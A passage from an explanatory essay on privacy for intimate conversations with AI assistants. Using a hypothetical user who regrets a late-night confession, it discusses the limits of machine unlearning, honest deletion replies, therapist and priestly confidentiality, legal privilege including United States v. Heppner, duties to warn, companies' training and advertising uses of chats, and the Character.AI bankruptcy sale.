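Most researchers therefore adjust the existing model. A common method raises the model's error on the text it should forget while keeping its error low on other text. This requires an example of what to forget, so a company would have to use Ruth's confession again to remove it. The method also tends to suppress information rather than remove it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most methods of this kind stop a model from producing the information under ordinary questioning, but the knowledge may remain in its parameters, where a cleverly worded prompt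 could recover it.

Researchers disagree about whether "machine unlearning" is an accurate term. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, cites one conference paper called *Unlearning isn't deletion* and another arguing that the term is overused. A memory store can reintroduce information that a model has unlearned. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to August 2026 and concluded that tests on models do not yet establish that information has been removed from a whole system, including its stored memories and later updates.

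For now, a company can honestly promise to keep Ruth's chat out of future training, but not that a model already trained on the chat no longer retains it. This gives the company a strong reason not to train on intimate conversations, or at least to wait long enough for people to change their minds.

### A reply to Ruth

Suppose that Ruth's assistant saved one note from the night. The application lets it delete notes and exclude a chat from later use, but only Ruth can delete the chat itself. A good reply to her retraction would be:

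> I've deleted the note I saved from last night, and I won't use that chat in later ones. The chat is still in your history, where anyone using your account can read it. You can delete it from the menu beside its title. You can't get it back afterwards, so you may want to copy anything you want to keep first. The company removes its own copy within 30 days, unless it has to keep it for security or legal reasons.

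The reply doesn't mention the affair or the drinking. Mentioning them would make Ruth read her confession again, show it to anyone looking over her shoulder, and record it in a second transcript. Ruth identified the conversation by its time, so the reply can too. If several conversations might match, the assistant should ask which evening she means.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* suggests showing users every message that the system is about to delete, with an explanation, and asking them to confirm. This would catch mistakes, but it would also show Ruth the whole night's conversation again. A list of dates and times, with the text hidden until she clicks, would let her check the selection without having to reread the messages.

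The assistant also doesn't ask why. Ruth doesn't have to give a reason, and asking for one invites another disclosure. Her request could mean deletion, suppression or reassurance, but the assistant doesn't need to ask which, because it can immediately do what is safe and leave the irreversible step to her. That suppresses the disclosure right away, and she knows what to do next if she wanted everything deleted.

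The assistant's account of a deletion has to come from the application, which should run the deletion, check that it worked, and give the model the result before it replies. If the deletion failed, the reply should tell the user. To exclude a chat, the application can mark it by its number without recording what it was about. An instruction such as "Never mention Ruth's affair" would create a new record of the affair.

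Ruth needs the remaining steps because, like most people in the FENCE study, she probably won't find the settings on her own. A button in the reply that opens the right menu would be even better.

One objection is that this is a lot of administration for someone who is ashamed. Ruth would probably prefer a warmer reply, such as "It's gone, and it's as if last night never happened," which might seem harmless if she wanted only reassurance. But the assistant can't tell whether that was all she wanted, and her husband could still open the chat. A promise not to bring the night up gives her some of the same comfort and is true, provided the application does exclude the chat. The retention details could go behind a link if users found them too much, but the sentence about her history should stay visible.

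A reply can be accurate and still treat a user badly: "You'd like me to forget that you're having an affair and have started drinking again. Could you tell me why? I can't delete conversations, so please consult our help centre." This repeats both secrets, asks her to justify herself and leaves her to find the deletion controls. A company worried only about false claims might well approve it.

If Ruth had also talked about ending her life, the assistant should still act on her retraction, but its reply should also ask whether she is safe now, without repeating her words. If a separate safety note exists, the assistant shouldn't imply that the note has been deleted too.

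### "Do you remember what I told you?"

Ruth doesn't get round to deleting the chat. A week later she asks the assistant whether it remembers what she told it that night. If the application works by giving the model her confession along with an instruction not to mention it, every short answer has a problem. "No" is a lie, and "Yes, about the affair" breaks the promise. "Yes, but you asked me not to mention it" is honest and would be fine if Ruth were certainly the one typing. But if her husband is typing, that answer tells him there is something to look for.

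The application can solve this by removing an excluded chat before anything reaches the model. The assistant can then reply, "I can't see a conversation like that from here. I don't see chats you've deleted or excluded, but your history shows any that are still saved." This is true whether or not the user has excluded anything, so it doesn't reveal to her husband that she has. He could still search the history himself, unless she has locked it.

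A plain "No, I don't remember" would also be accurate in that case, but it could mislead Ruth into thinking the record was gone. With the longer answer, she knows where to check. If she wants to return to the subject, she can open the old chat and let the assistant use it.

OpenAI doesn't specify whether "Don't mention this again" withholds the information from the model or only tells the model not to mention it. Users can't easily tell which, but the difference determines whether the assistant can answer Ruth without lying or giving her away. Companies should state which method they use.

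### When the user regrets the deletion

Now suppose Ruth did delete the chat. By Thursday she wants it back, because it contained a plan for getting through the weekend sober. OpenAI tells users that they can't restore a deleted chat, even through its support staff, although its systems may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

Products already add extra steps before some deletions. According to Anthropic, Claude's Android app asks users to tap "Delete" a second time. OpenAI requires users to type their email address and the word "DELETE" to close a ChatGPT account on the web. These steps prevent accidental deletions, but they do little to prevent deletions that users later regret, because someone deleting in shame at 2 a.m. will complete them anyway.

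A waiting period would help more. Ruth's judgement may be no better when she deletes a conversation than when she confessed, and the conversation can matter later for reasons she didn't foresee. It might contain her only dated record of a partner's threats, and the partner might be the one who deleted it, using her account. A week in which she could restore the chat would protect her whether she or her partner deleted it.

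But some people need the words gone immediately. A woman who expects her partner to search her account tonight can't wait a week, and if she can restore the chat, he can force her to. A court or a hacker might also get the chat before it is deleted. A delay is also somewhat insulting to an adult who has given a clear instruction, because it implies that she doesn't mean it yet.

Letting the user choose would meet both groups' needs. The application could hide a deleted chat at once and stop all use of it, including for memory and training, then let her restore it for seven days with a passcode. Beside this option, in equally large type, it could offer "Delete permanently now". The seven days should be the default because someone who needs immediate deletion usually knows to ask for it, while the person who will want her plan back on Thursday doesn't know that yet. The delay would add little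 exposure inside the company if the company already takes up to 30 days to clear its own copy.

The assistant should delete the saved memory immediately and offer a waiting period only for the chat. The memory is short enough for Ruth to repeat in a sentence, and keeping it risks the resurfacing she asked the assistant to prevent. Its reply about the chat would then say "You can restore it for seven days, or delete it permanently now" instead of "You can't get it back afterwards."

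## Do therapists' confidentiality rules fit AI assistants?

If Ruth had told a therapist about the affair and the relapse, she could not have had the record of the session deleted the next morning. Therapists must keep what they hear confidential, but they must also write some of it down and store it for years. People who want chats to be as private as therapy are usually thinking only of the confidentiality.

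The American Psychological Association's ethics code sets out the main confidentiality rules for American psychologists. A psychologist may pass on what a client told her without his consent only if the law requires it, or permits it for a valid purpose such as protecting someone from harm. She normally explains these limits before the work begins. When she asks a colleague for advice about a client, she leaves out details that could identify him. Her reports include only what their purpose calls for, and an assistant that writes Ruth's cover letter from her work history alone follows much the same rule.

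### What goes in the file

The American Psychological Association's *Record Keeping Guidelines* (2007) cover the psychologist's own records. For each substantive contact, she notes the date, the length of the session, the kind of service and how the client seems to be doing. She uses her judgement about how much more to write. Some clients ask for a minimal record or make it a condition of treatment, and she then has to decide whether she can treat them on those terms.

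The association also warns that notes made in a crisis can mislead people who read them later. If a client was violent only during a psychotic episode, the psychologist should record that context along with the violence. By this standard, "User has relapsed into drinking" is a bad note about Ruth because it leaves out the state she was in.

Removing a note is much harder than keeping it short, because many laws and rules of evidence forbid a psychologist to alter or remove information once she has recorded it. Where no other rule applies, the association suggests keeping an adult's full record for seven years after the last service. It adopted this guidance in 2007 for a ten-year term, so it is better evidence of how psychologists think about records than of current retention periods. CRPO, which regulates psychotherapists in Ontario, requires them to keep a client's record for at least ten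 years after the last contact, and a child's until the client is at least 28. The New Zealand Psychologists Board's *Keeping Records of Psychological Services* (2026) classifies every psychologist as a health practitioner, so the laws on health records apply whatever her specialty.

Suppose Ruth tells her therapist about an affair and later asks her to forget it. The therapist could agree not to raise it and to write less in future. She could also add a dated note that Ruth now sees the affair differently, but she could not destroy the original record. Anyone who thinks users should be able to erase a chat therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on therapists' rules.

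Psychologists' duty to keep records doesn't mean that AI companies should refuse to erase chats. Psychologists keep records to give good care, to let a colleague take over if they die, to get paid by insurers, and to answer complaints. Only the last reason applies strongly to an assistant. If the advice Ruth got at 2 a.m. had been dangerous, she could use the transcript as evidence. That gives her a reason to keep a copy, but it is a poor reason for the company to refuse to delete the chat when she asks. The ban on altering records stops professionals from destroying evidence of their own mistakes. It should also stop a company from wiping transcripts on its own initiative after a complaint, but a user who wants her own words deleted isn't hiding anyone's malpractice.

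HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, gives psychotherapy notes extra protection. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions*, part of the government's online text of federal regulations, defines these as a mental-health professional's notes on the contents of a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the medical record. Medication, session times, test results and summaries of the diagnosis, treatment plan and progress don't count. According to HHS's *Does HIPAA provide extra protections for mental health information*, a page from the US health department, a provider needs the patient's authorisation to share these notes with almost anyone, even another clinician treating the patient. The department's reasons are that the notes are particularly sensitive and rarely useful to anyone except the therapist who wrote them.

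In Ruth's case, the relapse and the treatment plan would go in the medical record. Her account of how the affair began, and the names she called herself, would go in the notes. An assistant could similarly keep "Leave alcohol out of recipes" in general memory and leave the story in one old chat that no other chat can search. HIPAA doesn't require an ordinary assistant to do this, because its definition of these notes covers only those by a health-care provider. The idea is still worth copying, but it has a weakness. If a therapist puts the story in the ordinary record, it loses the extra protection.

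The association also advises psychologists in hospitals, schools and prisons, where other staff can read the file, to record only what the organisation requires and what they need to describe the service accurately. They should keep more sensitive material separately if the rules allow. A general-purpose assistant is more like a hospital than a private practice, because it may use the same stored facts about Ruth to help with her recipes, her tax return and her cover letter. It should therefore store less about her than a therapist would keep on file.

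### When a client regrets telling

Therapists are familiar with regret about disclosure. *Self-Disclosure in Psychotherapy*, by the clinical psychologist Barry Farber, describes how a person sharing a secret may wonder, while still speaking, whether it is worth the risk, and may fear that the listener will pass it on. In 2004, Farber, Kathryn Berano and Joseph Capobianco published interviews with 21 clients, for whom disclosure tended to bring shame and anxiety at first, and later relief and pride.

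Baumann (2014) asked clients about secrets they had revealed in therapy and secrets they were still keeping, and about half had both. The revealed secrets mostly concerned relationships, and clients told them because they trusted the therapist and expected some benefit. The secrets they kept, out of shame or embarrassment, were mostly sexual. When clients first disclosed a secret, they felt about as much negative emotion as positive. Marks (2017) followed 39 clients and their trainee therapists at a community clinic, collecting data after every session. Clients revealed secrets more often than they concealed them, though they did neither very often.

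These findings suggest that feeling bad the next morning doesn't reliably predict whether Ruth will still regret the disclosure in a month, which is one more reason to let her restore a chat for a week after deleting it. But the findings come from people who had a therapist to go back to. Anyone who felt too exposed to return would be missing from later measurements. Relief may also depend on how the therapist responded, and an assistant may not respond as well. The researchers also didn't offer anyone the chance to have the disclosure erased.

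Therapists commonly respond to such regret by talking about it. They ask what it was like to say the thing, look out for shame, and return to the subject in the next session if the client has gone quiet. Farber's interviewees thought therapists should pursue material that is hard to disclose. Half of this is good advice for an assistant. If Ruth writes at 2:30 a.m. that she feels sick at having told anyone, the assistant can respond to that, because it is what she is talking about. But returning to it a week later, when she opens a chat about a job application, would be resurfacing. Her therapist can return to it because Ruth has booked an hour for that purpose, and the therapist can see from her face when to stop.

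Under the ethics code, a psychologist should also avoid taking on a second role with a client, such as employer or business partner, if it could reasonably impair the psychologist's judgement or harm the client. Ruth's therapist doesn't edit her cover letters or plan her dinners. A general-purpose assistant does all of these jobs, often in the same afternoon. Because it can't decline the second role, it has to keep what it learns in one role out of the others.

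### The rule for priests

The Catholic rule on confession covers this better than the therapist's rule does. Canon 983 of the Code of Canon Law forbids a priest to betray anyone who confesses to him, by words or in any other manner, for any reason. Canon 984 forbids him to use what he heard to that person's detriment, even when there is no danger of revealing it. If he holds authority over others, he may not use what he learned in confession to govern them at all. Suppose Ruth confesses her relapse to a priest who also runs the school where she teaches. He can't pass her over for a post because of the relapse, even if he gives no reason and nobody guesses.

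A priest who did that would still have kept the secret, and so would an assistant that left demanding jobs off Ruth's list. A duty not to tell doesn't prevent either, but Canon 984 treats using the secret as wrong in itself.

It is harder to say how far the ban should go. The ban's general rule covers only harmful use, so a company could defend the shorter job list as being for Ruth's own good. The rule for priests in authority rules out that defence because it forbids any use in the other role, even a kind one. An assistant should follow the stricter rule unless Ruth brings the matter up herself or her request can't be answered well without it.

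Two related rules for priests support conclusions about assistants already reached on other grounds. Under Canon 979, a priest must question with discretion and not ask for an accomplice's name, and Ruth's assistant has just as little need for her lover's name. In 2019 the Apostolic Penitentiary, the Vatican office responsible for matters of confession, wrote that a priest may not mention a confession afterwards, even to the penitent, without her explicit and preferably unrequested consent. If the assistant likewise waits for Ruth to offer consent, it avoids reminding her of her drinking by asking permission to discuss it.

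A software company could not adopt the Catholic seal of confession in full, because the seal has no exception for a murder the priest could prevent or a child who is still being abused. A Church may hold that position on religious grounds, which a software company doesn't have. In 2025 Washington State tried to make priests report abuse they learned of in confession, but a federal judge blocked the requirement.

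The seal also depends entirely on the priest's self-discipline, because he still remembers the confession and has to act as if he didn't. An application can instead keep a user's confession from reaching the model.

### Confidentiality and privilege

Confidentiality is a duty not to tell, while privilege is a right to keep evidence out of court. A friend who swears to keep Ruth's secret has a duty of confidentiality, but a judge can still order the friend to testify.

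*Jaffee v. Redmond*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1996, began after a police officer, Mary Lu Redmond, shot a man dead. She then had about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. The man's family sued and asked for Beyer's notes. The trial judge ordered the two women to hand them over, and they refused. Their refusal hurt Redmond's defence, because the judge told the jury that it could presume the notes were unfavourable to her, and the jury awarded the family $545,000.

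The Supreme Court held that the conversations and notes were privileged. The justices reasoned that therapy depends on frank disclosure, and that the mere possibility of a court hearing it may stop people from speaking. They thought the privilege would deprive courts of little evidence, because without it patients would never make most of the damaging statements. They also refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence against the patient's privacy case by case, because patients could not then predict whether their words would be protected.

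The privilege protects what patients and licensed psychotherapists tell each other in confidence during diagnosis or treatment. Ruth's assistant is not a licensed psychotherapist, so the privilege does not cover her 2 a.m. chat, however much it resembled a therapy session.

Courts began to rule directly on AI chats in 2026, though the chats concerned legal advice rather than therapy. In *United States v. Heppner*, federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) believed he was the first in the country to decide whether privilege protects what someone types into a public AI service about a criminal investigation. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, an executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was a target, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents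 recording these exchanges.

Rakoff held that the exchanges were not privileged, for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Third, Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice in the relevant sense, since his lawyers had not told him to use it and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Rakoff found this third point harder to decide than the others.

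If a company improved its privacy policy, that would remove only one of Rakoff's reasons. He wrote that the absence of a lawyer was enough by itself to defeat the claim. An AI's lack of a licence would probably also defeat a claim of therapist's privilege. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* compares Heppner's chats to a Google search, which doesn't become privileged because its subject is sensitive.

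One footnote could matter more to Ruth than the main holding. Heppner's lawyers suggested that he had typed things they told him into Claude, and Rakoff answered that Heppner gave up any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. If other courts apply this reasoning to therapy, Ruth could weaken the protection of her sessions by pasting her therapist's remarks into a chat and asking what they meant. Few people would guess that something so ordinary carries this risk. The ruling may be narrower than the footnote suggests, however. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reads it as not holding that using AI in itself gives up privilege, and lists questions it leaves open, such as whether a private AI tool or a different privacy policy would change the analysis.

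The AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs Rakoff's decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which another federal court, in Michigan, reached the opposite result under a related rule. A woman representing herself had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the court protected that material as work product, the legal term for what a party prepares for litigation. A party loses this protection by letting an opponent see the material, and typing it into ChatGPT doesn't do that. The decision helps people without lawyers, but it wouldn't help Ruth, who was not preparing a lawsuit when she confessed.

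She might still face one. If her marriage ends and the couple fight over custody, her husband's lawyer could ask her for any chats about drinking. Heppner's documents came from his own home, so a company's promise to guard its servers would not have helped him. Ruth also couldn't safely delete the chat at that stage, because courts punish people who destroy evidence they know a case will need. She would have to delete it before she had reason to expect a dispute.

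### Should there be an AI privilege?

Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said conversations with AI should have the "same concept of privacy" as those with a therapist, and confirmed that OpenAI has to hand over chats if it receives a subpoena.

The best argument for Altman's position is in *Jaffee*. The justices extended the privilege to social workers partly because social workers' clients often include poor people who can't afford a psychiatrist, and they agreed with the lower court that protecting only the more expensive counselling served no public purpose. Several of the chatbot users Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had given up therapy because of its price or couldn't get it at all. If the law protects what people tell a therapist but not the same words typed into a free chatbot, it gives less privacy to people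 who can't afford therapy.

In *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay that Rakoff quotes, law professor Ira Robbins argues that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline for breaking them. A therapist who gossips about Ruth, for example, can lose the licence she needs to work. Just and Elvevåg (2026) point out in *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* that chatbot users may feel cared for without any of the professional obligations that normally come with care, and that nobody has settled who is accountable when a chatbot harms someone.

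*Jaffee* also contains an argument against extending the privilege to chatbots. The justices expected the privilege to exclude little evidence, because patients would keep quiet without it. People already confide in chatbots without protection, so a privilege would remove evidence that now exists, including messages from people planning crimes. This argument is good but may not last, because many users don't know how exposed they are. If chats start turning up in custody hearings, users may become as guarded as the justices feared patients would be.

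Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Jaffee*, observed that people have long taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, none of whom can refuse to testify. An assistant seems similar to the bartender, except that it keeps a record of every word, so a court can get a timestamped transcript instead of a hazy recollection. That difference justifies some protection for chats, even if it doesn't justify a full privilege.

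Any privilege would also need a boundary that people know in advance. Protecting whole accounts would shield Heppner's reports along with Ruth's confession. Protecting only "emotional" conversations would leave judges to decide afterwards which ones qualify, which brings back the uncertainty that the Supreme Court rejected. The most workable version would cover a separate service that takes on a therapist's obligations, with supervision by licensed clinicians, a regulator that hears complaints, and limits on what the company does with the chats. Users would know when they were using it. The privilege should belong to the user, as a patient's does, so that a company sued over its chatbot's advice could not use it to hide the transcript from the user.

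Until a legislature creates something like that, an assistant shouldn't call a chat confidential, and it should plainly say yes if a user asks whether a court could read the chat.

### When someone is in danger

Therapists' confidentiality has limits, and the best known comes from a killing in California. In August 1969 a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman. As her parents' lawsuit described it, the psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they released him because he seemed rational. The head of psychiatry then ordered the psychologist's notes and his letter to the police destroyed. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

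In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who finds, or by professional standards should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That can mean warning the victim or telling the police. One dissenting judge, William Clark, predicted that the duty would keep dangerous people away from treatment and so lead to more violence. Some states allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it. Therapists throughout the United States must, however, report suspected child abuse.

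Whether any of this should apply to a chatbot is an open question. Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, reviewed 101 articles on chatbots in the role of therapist. Some writers asked whether a chatbot could or should follow the duty to warn, and whether anyone should trace a user who threatens somebody. Others said it was unclear what form a duty to report harm should take, and wanted clinicians to supervise. Only 11 of the articles used empirical methods, so the debate rests on little empirical evidence.

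Companies have written their own rules. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may go to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It also planned to let users name a trusted contact it could alert in a crisis, and it has since introduced alerts for parents who link their accounts to a teenager's.

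After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company had concluded that the chats showed no credible or imminent plan. It later said that it had widened its criteria for contacting the police.

Broader criteria for flagging users catch more people who mean no harm. Rakoff mentions an AI service with more than 800 million weekly users. Suppose that one in a million of them, or 800 people, is planning an attack. If software detected all of them but also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other users, it would flag about 80,000 harmless people, or 100 for each dangerous one. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises in screening for any rare event. A therapist who worries about a patient has met him, perhaps over months, and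 can ask him another question before she calls anyone, while a reviewer has only the text, which may be part of a thriller, a joke or something written on a bad night.

A therapist may disclose a client's secrets only in narrow circumstances and, in many places, must do so when a life is at risk. The policy Rakoff examined let Anthropic disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena. The company therefore had more freedom to pass on Ruth's secrets than her therapist would, and it had no clear equivalent of the therapist's duty to protect a victim.

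Companies should move towards the therapist's position on both counts. They should tell users at the start when a person may read a chat and when the police may hear of it, as psychologists explain the limits of confidentiality before the work begins. A trained person should review every case before the company contacts anyone outside, and the company should then share only what the recipient needs in order to help. Suppose Ruth named her husband as her trusted contact two years ago. If she writes about ending her life, he needs to know that she may be in danger and that he should call her now. He doesn't need the transcript, which would also tell him about the affair.

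Child abuse is harder to fit into this scheme. US law requires online services to report sexual images of children that they find, but a written description is much less certain evidence of abuse. A user who writes about a violent father may be a nine-year-old describing the present or a fifty-year-old remembering childhood. A therapist would know which, and an assistant can ask. If a child seems to be in danger now, the assistant should help the user reach someone who can act, and a human reviewer should decide whether to report. When an adult finally tells someone about abuse in her own childhood, that should not trigger a police referral.

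A threat still needs attention after the user retracts it. If Ruth had written that she was going to kill her lover's wife, then asked the assistant the next morning to forget it, a therapist would consider her change of heart but still ask about the threat. A company should do the same, and keep what the reviewers need until they have finished. The reviewers don't need the details of her drinking and the affair, so the company can delete those when she asks.

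## What may the company do with intimate conversations?

Besides checking a stored confession for threats, a company can train a new model on Ruth's chat, have people read it to judge the answers, use it to personalise her later replies, or use it to choose the advertisements she sees. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law professor Christakis (2026) compared the uses that five companies allowed themselves. He collected the policies, help pages and settings screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, the Chinese service DeepSeek and xAI's Grok between 1 and 23 February 2026, so some terms may have changed since. He studied what the companies said they might do with chats, which may be more than they actually do.

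| Service | Training on chats | Reading by people | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user switches it off | Staff and contractors, for safety, support and improvement | US test on the Free and Go plans, personalised unless the user switches that off |
| Gemini | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Reviewers see some chats, detached from the account | None in the app |
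| Claude | On unless the user switches it off | For safety, and for improvement depending on settings | None |
| Grok | On unless the user switches it off | Authorised staff, to improve the model and investigate misuse | None disclosed in the chat, but the social network X, which includes Grok, carries advertisements |
| DeepSeek | Allowed, with an opt-out that the company doesn't clearly explain | Authorised staff, when necessary | None disclosed |

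### Training and human review

Companies can sometimes train on a chat even if the user has opted out. If a ChatGPT or Grok user rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the whole conversation. Ruth might click the thumbs-up under the reply that calmed her and so let the company train on her confession. Christakis thinks companies should stop doing this, or at least warn people before treating a rating as permission. Anthropic also allows itself to improve its safety software using chats that the software has flagged, whatever the user chose.

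Opting out can also mean losing chat history. ChatGPT users keep theirs, but Gemini users who turn off "Keep Activity" lose theirs, apart from a copy that Google stores for up to 72 hours. On Gemini, Ruth would have to choose between saving her plan for a sober weekend and keeping it out of training. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone". Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, whom Christakis quotes, object that this wording makes people feel guilty for refusing.

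It is uncertain how much harm training does to someone like Ruth. Researchers at Stanford and Yale got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book by asking it to complete sentences from the text. Christakis points out that they had the book to prompt it with, while a stranger wouldn't have the opening lines of Ruth's confession. He found few public cases of a mainstream chatbot repeating an identifiable person's private chat, but no company guarantees that this won't happen.

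A more immediate worry is that a person will read the chat. All five companies reserve some right to have people read chats, and users usually can't find out whether anyone has read theirs. Google and Anthropic detach a chat from the user's account before review, but if Ruth named her husband, her employer and her town, the text would still identify her. Google honestly warns Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but Ruth could follow that advice only by not asking her question.

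Christakis suggests notifying users when a chat goes to a reviewer, or giving them a log of who has had access. The log is better for intimate chats, because a notification that someone has read the conversation from 2 a.m. on Tuesday would remind Ruth of that night, and her husband might see it first.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for US adults on its free plan and its cheap Go plan. Less than two years earlier, Sam Altman had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort. The advertisements appear below the answer, and OpenAI says they don't influence what ChatGPT writes. It also says advertisers receive only overall performance figures, not the chats.

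By default, OpenAI may use a person's past chats and memories to choose advertisements. If she turns personalisation off, it uses only the current conversation. OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics and out of temporary chats, so Ruth shouldn't see one beside her confession. But the confession might still influence which advertisement she sees a week later when she asks for a recipe.

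Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no advertisements. People who use a chatbot because they can't afford therapy are therefore the most likely to be on a plan with advertising.

Other companies have taken different positions. Anthropic promised in February that Claude would stay free of advertisements, and said it would explain its reasons if it reconsidered. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that Google had "no plans whatsoever" for advertisements in Gemini. By August, Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* listed Google among the companies exploring advertising on their chatbots. Meta uses conversations with its assistant to personalise advertisements across its services, except conversations about certain sensitive topics, including health, politics and religion. That exception would probably cover Ruth's conversations about her drinking,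 as a health topic, but might not cover those about her affair.

Memory makes all of these uses easier. Christakis warns in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that companies can use a profile built up over months for training, review and advertising, as well as for better answers. A memory gate that keeps the relapse out of Ruth's profile would give her some protection from advertisers too, but it wouldn't be enough if the company also used her old chats to choose advertisements.

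### Separating health records from other chats

A company can promise to treat one kind of information differently. ChatGPT's Health plugin, which OpenAI offers to some users, connects the assistant to medical providers, Apple Health and Android Health Connect. According to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, the company doesn't use the records it receives this way to train its main models or target advertisements.

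But OpenAI's promise covers the records, not everything a user says about them. If Ruth connects her medical file and asks about a liver test, OpenAI may use that conversation to improve its models, depending on her settings. A raised liver value that stays out of training as part of her file could therefore still enter it through her question. If memory is on, the conversation can also create memories that shape other chats. And if she describes her drinking in an ordinary chat without the plugin, these terms don't apply.

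Christakis proposes a stronger separation, which he calls Sealed Mode. A user would enter it through a clearly labelled option such as "Health & Wellbeing". The company wouldn't train on those chats or use them for advertising, and would delete them quickly. It would let people read them only in exceptional cases, and would record that access. The assistant could remember things between sealed chats, but couldn't use those memories in other chats.

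The company would also use technical measures where it could to limit what it can do with conversations, so that users didn't have to rely on its promises. Apple already does something similar with Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on servers designed to keep no data afterwards and to prevent Apple from accessing it. Christakis adds that AI companies can hardly ask courts to stay out of intimate chats that the companies feel free to reuse.

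Sealed Mode would suit someone who sits down to discuss a diagnosis. It suits Ruth less well, because she would have had to notice at 2 a.m. that she was about to say something worth sealing. Christakis also suggests that the health mode could refuse unrelated requests, so that people can't use it to hide abuse of the system, but Ruth's drinking and her affair were part of the same story. A company could let her seal a chat the next morning. This would prevent new uses of the chat, though it couldn't undo earlier ones, and she would keep the advice.

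### The sale of Character.AI

Even if a company keeps its promises, its users' conversations may be sold to another company. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its assets included users' conversations. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that it asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims on them.

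On 16 November, a company called Smirks and Pangs signed a contract to buy Character.AI for $10 million. It was the only bidder disclosed at that point. Its owners had set it up a day before Character.AI picked it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The deal needed a court order to move users' chats without asking them again, and its privacy promises would end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for the sale, but the draft contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

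A week later, 42 attorneys general objected. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The proposed sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The company had linked each chat to a profile and an IP address, and given some users risk scores. It had told users it wouldn't sell their personal information. Under the sale's terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or delete a chat when a user asked, and could sell the data again.

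Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would run the service and receive adults' information so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The transfer would not include the accounts of users under 18 or their data. The court has yet to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

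The company has a point about continuity, since the companion-app users who worried about losing their chats would hate for a court to delete everything. But someone who confided in a chatbot "therapist" two years ago, regretted it and never logged in again gains nothing from the transfer, and is also the user least likely to hear about it.

The seller could meet both needs by transferring a chat history only if its owner logs in and agrees, and deleting the rest after a few months. The buyer would probably pay less, leaving less for Character.AI's creditors. That loss matters, but the creditors lent to or supplied a business, while the users never agreed to let their confessions secure its debts.

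A privacy policy mainly binds the company that wrote it. A bankrupt company that is closing down also loses one reason to honour its policy, because it no longer needs a good reputation. OpenAI's health terms allow it to disclose personal data in connection with a business transaction. *The New Distressed Asset*, a note from the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that a buyer may still have duties under privacy law. A company can also weaken its promises without being sold. Anthropic didn't train on ordinary consumer chats until September 2025, when it began doing so by default, and OpenAI went from calling advertising a last resort to testing it.

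Measures that a new owner can't reverse protect Ruth better. The company can't sell a chat it has already deleted. If it has encrypted the chat with a key that only she holds, the buyer can't read it. These measures protect her from a careless or desperate owner as well as a dishonest one.

### Chats that users publish by mistake

Users can also expose intimate chats themselves. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot let people create a shareable web link to a conversation. Ruth might send one to her sister to ask whether the advice about her marriage is any good. Anyone who finds the link can read the conversation, though Ruth would probably think of it as a private message.

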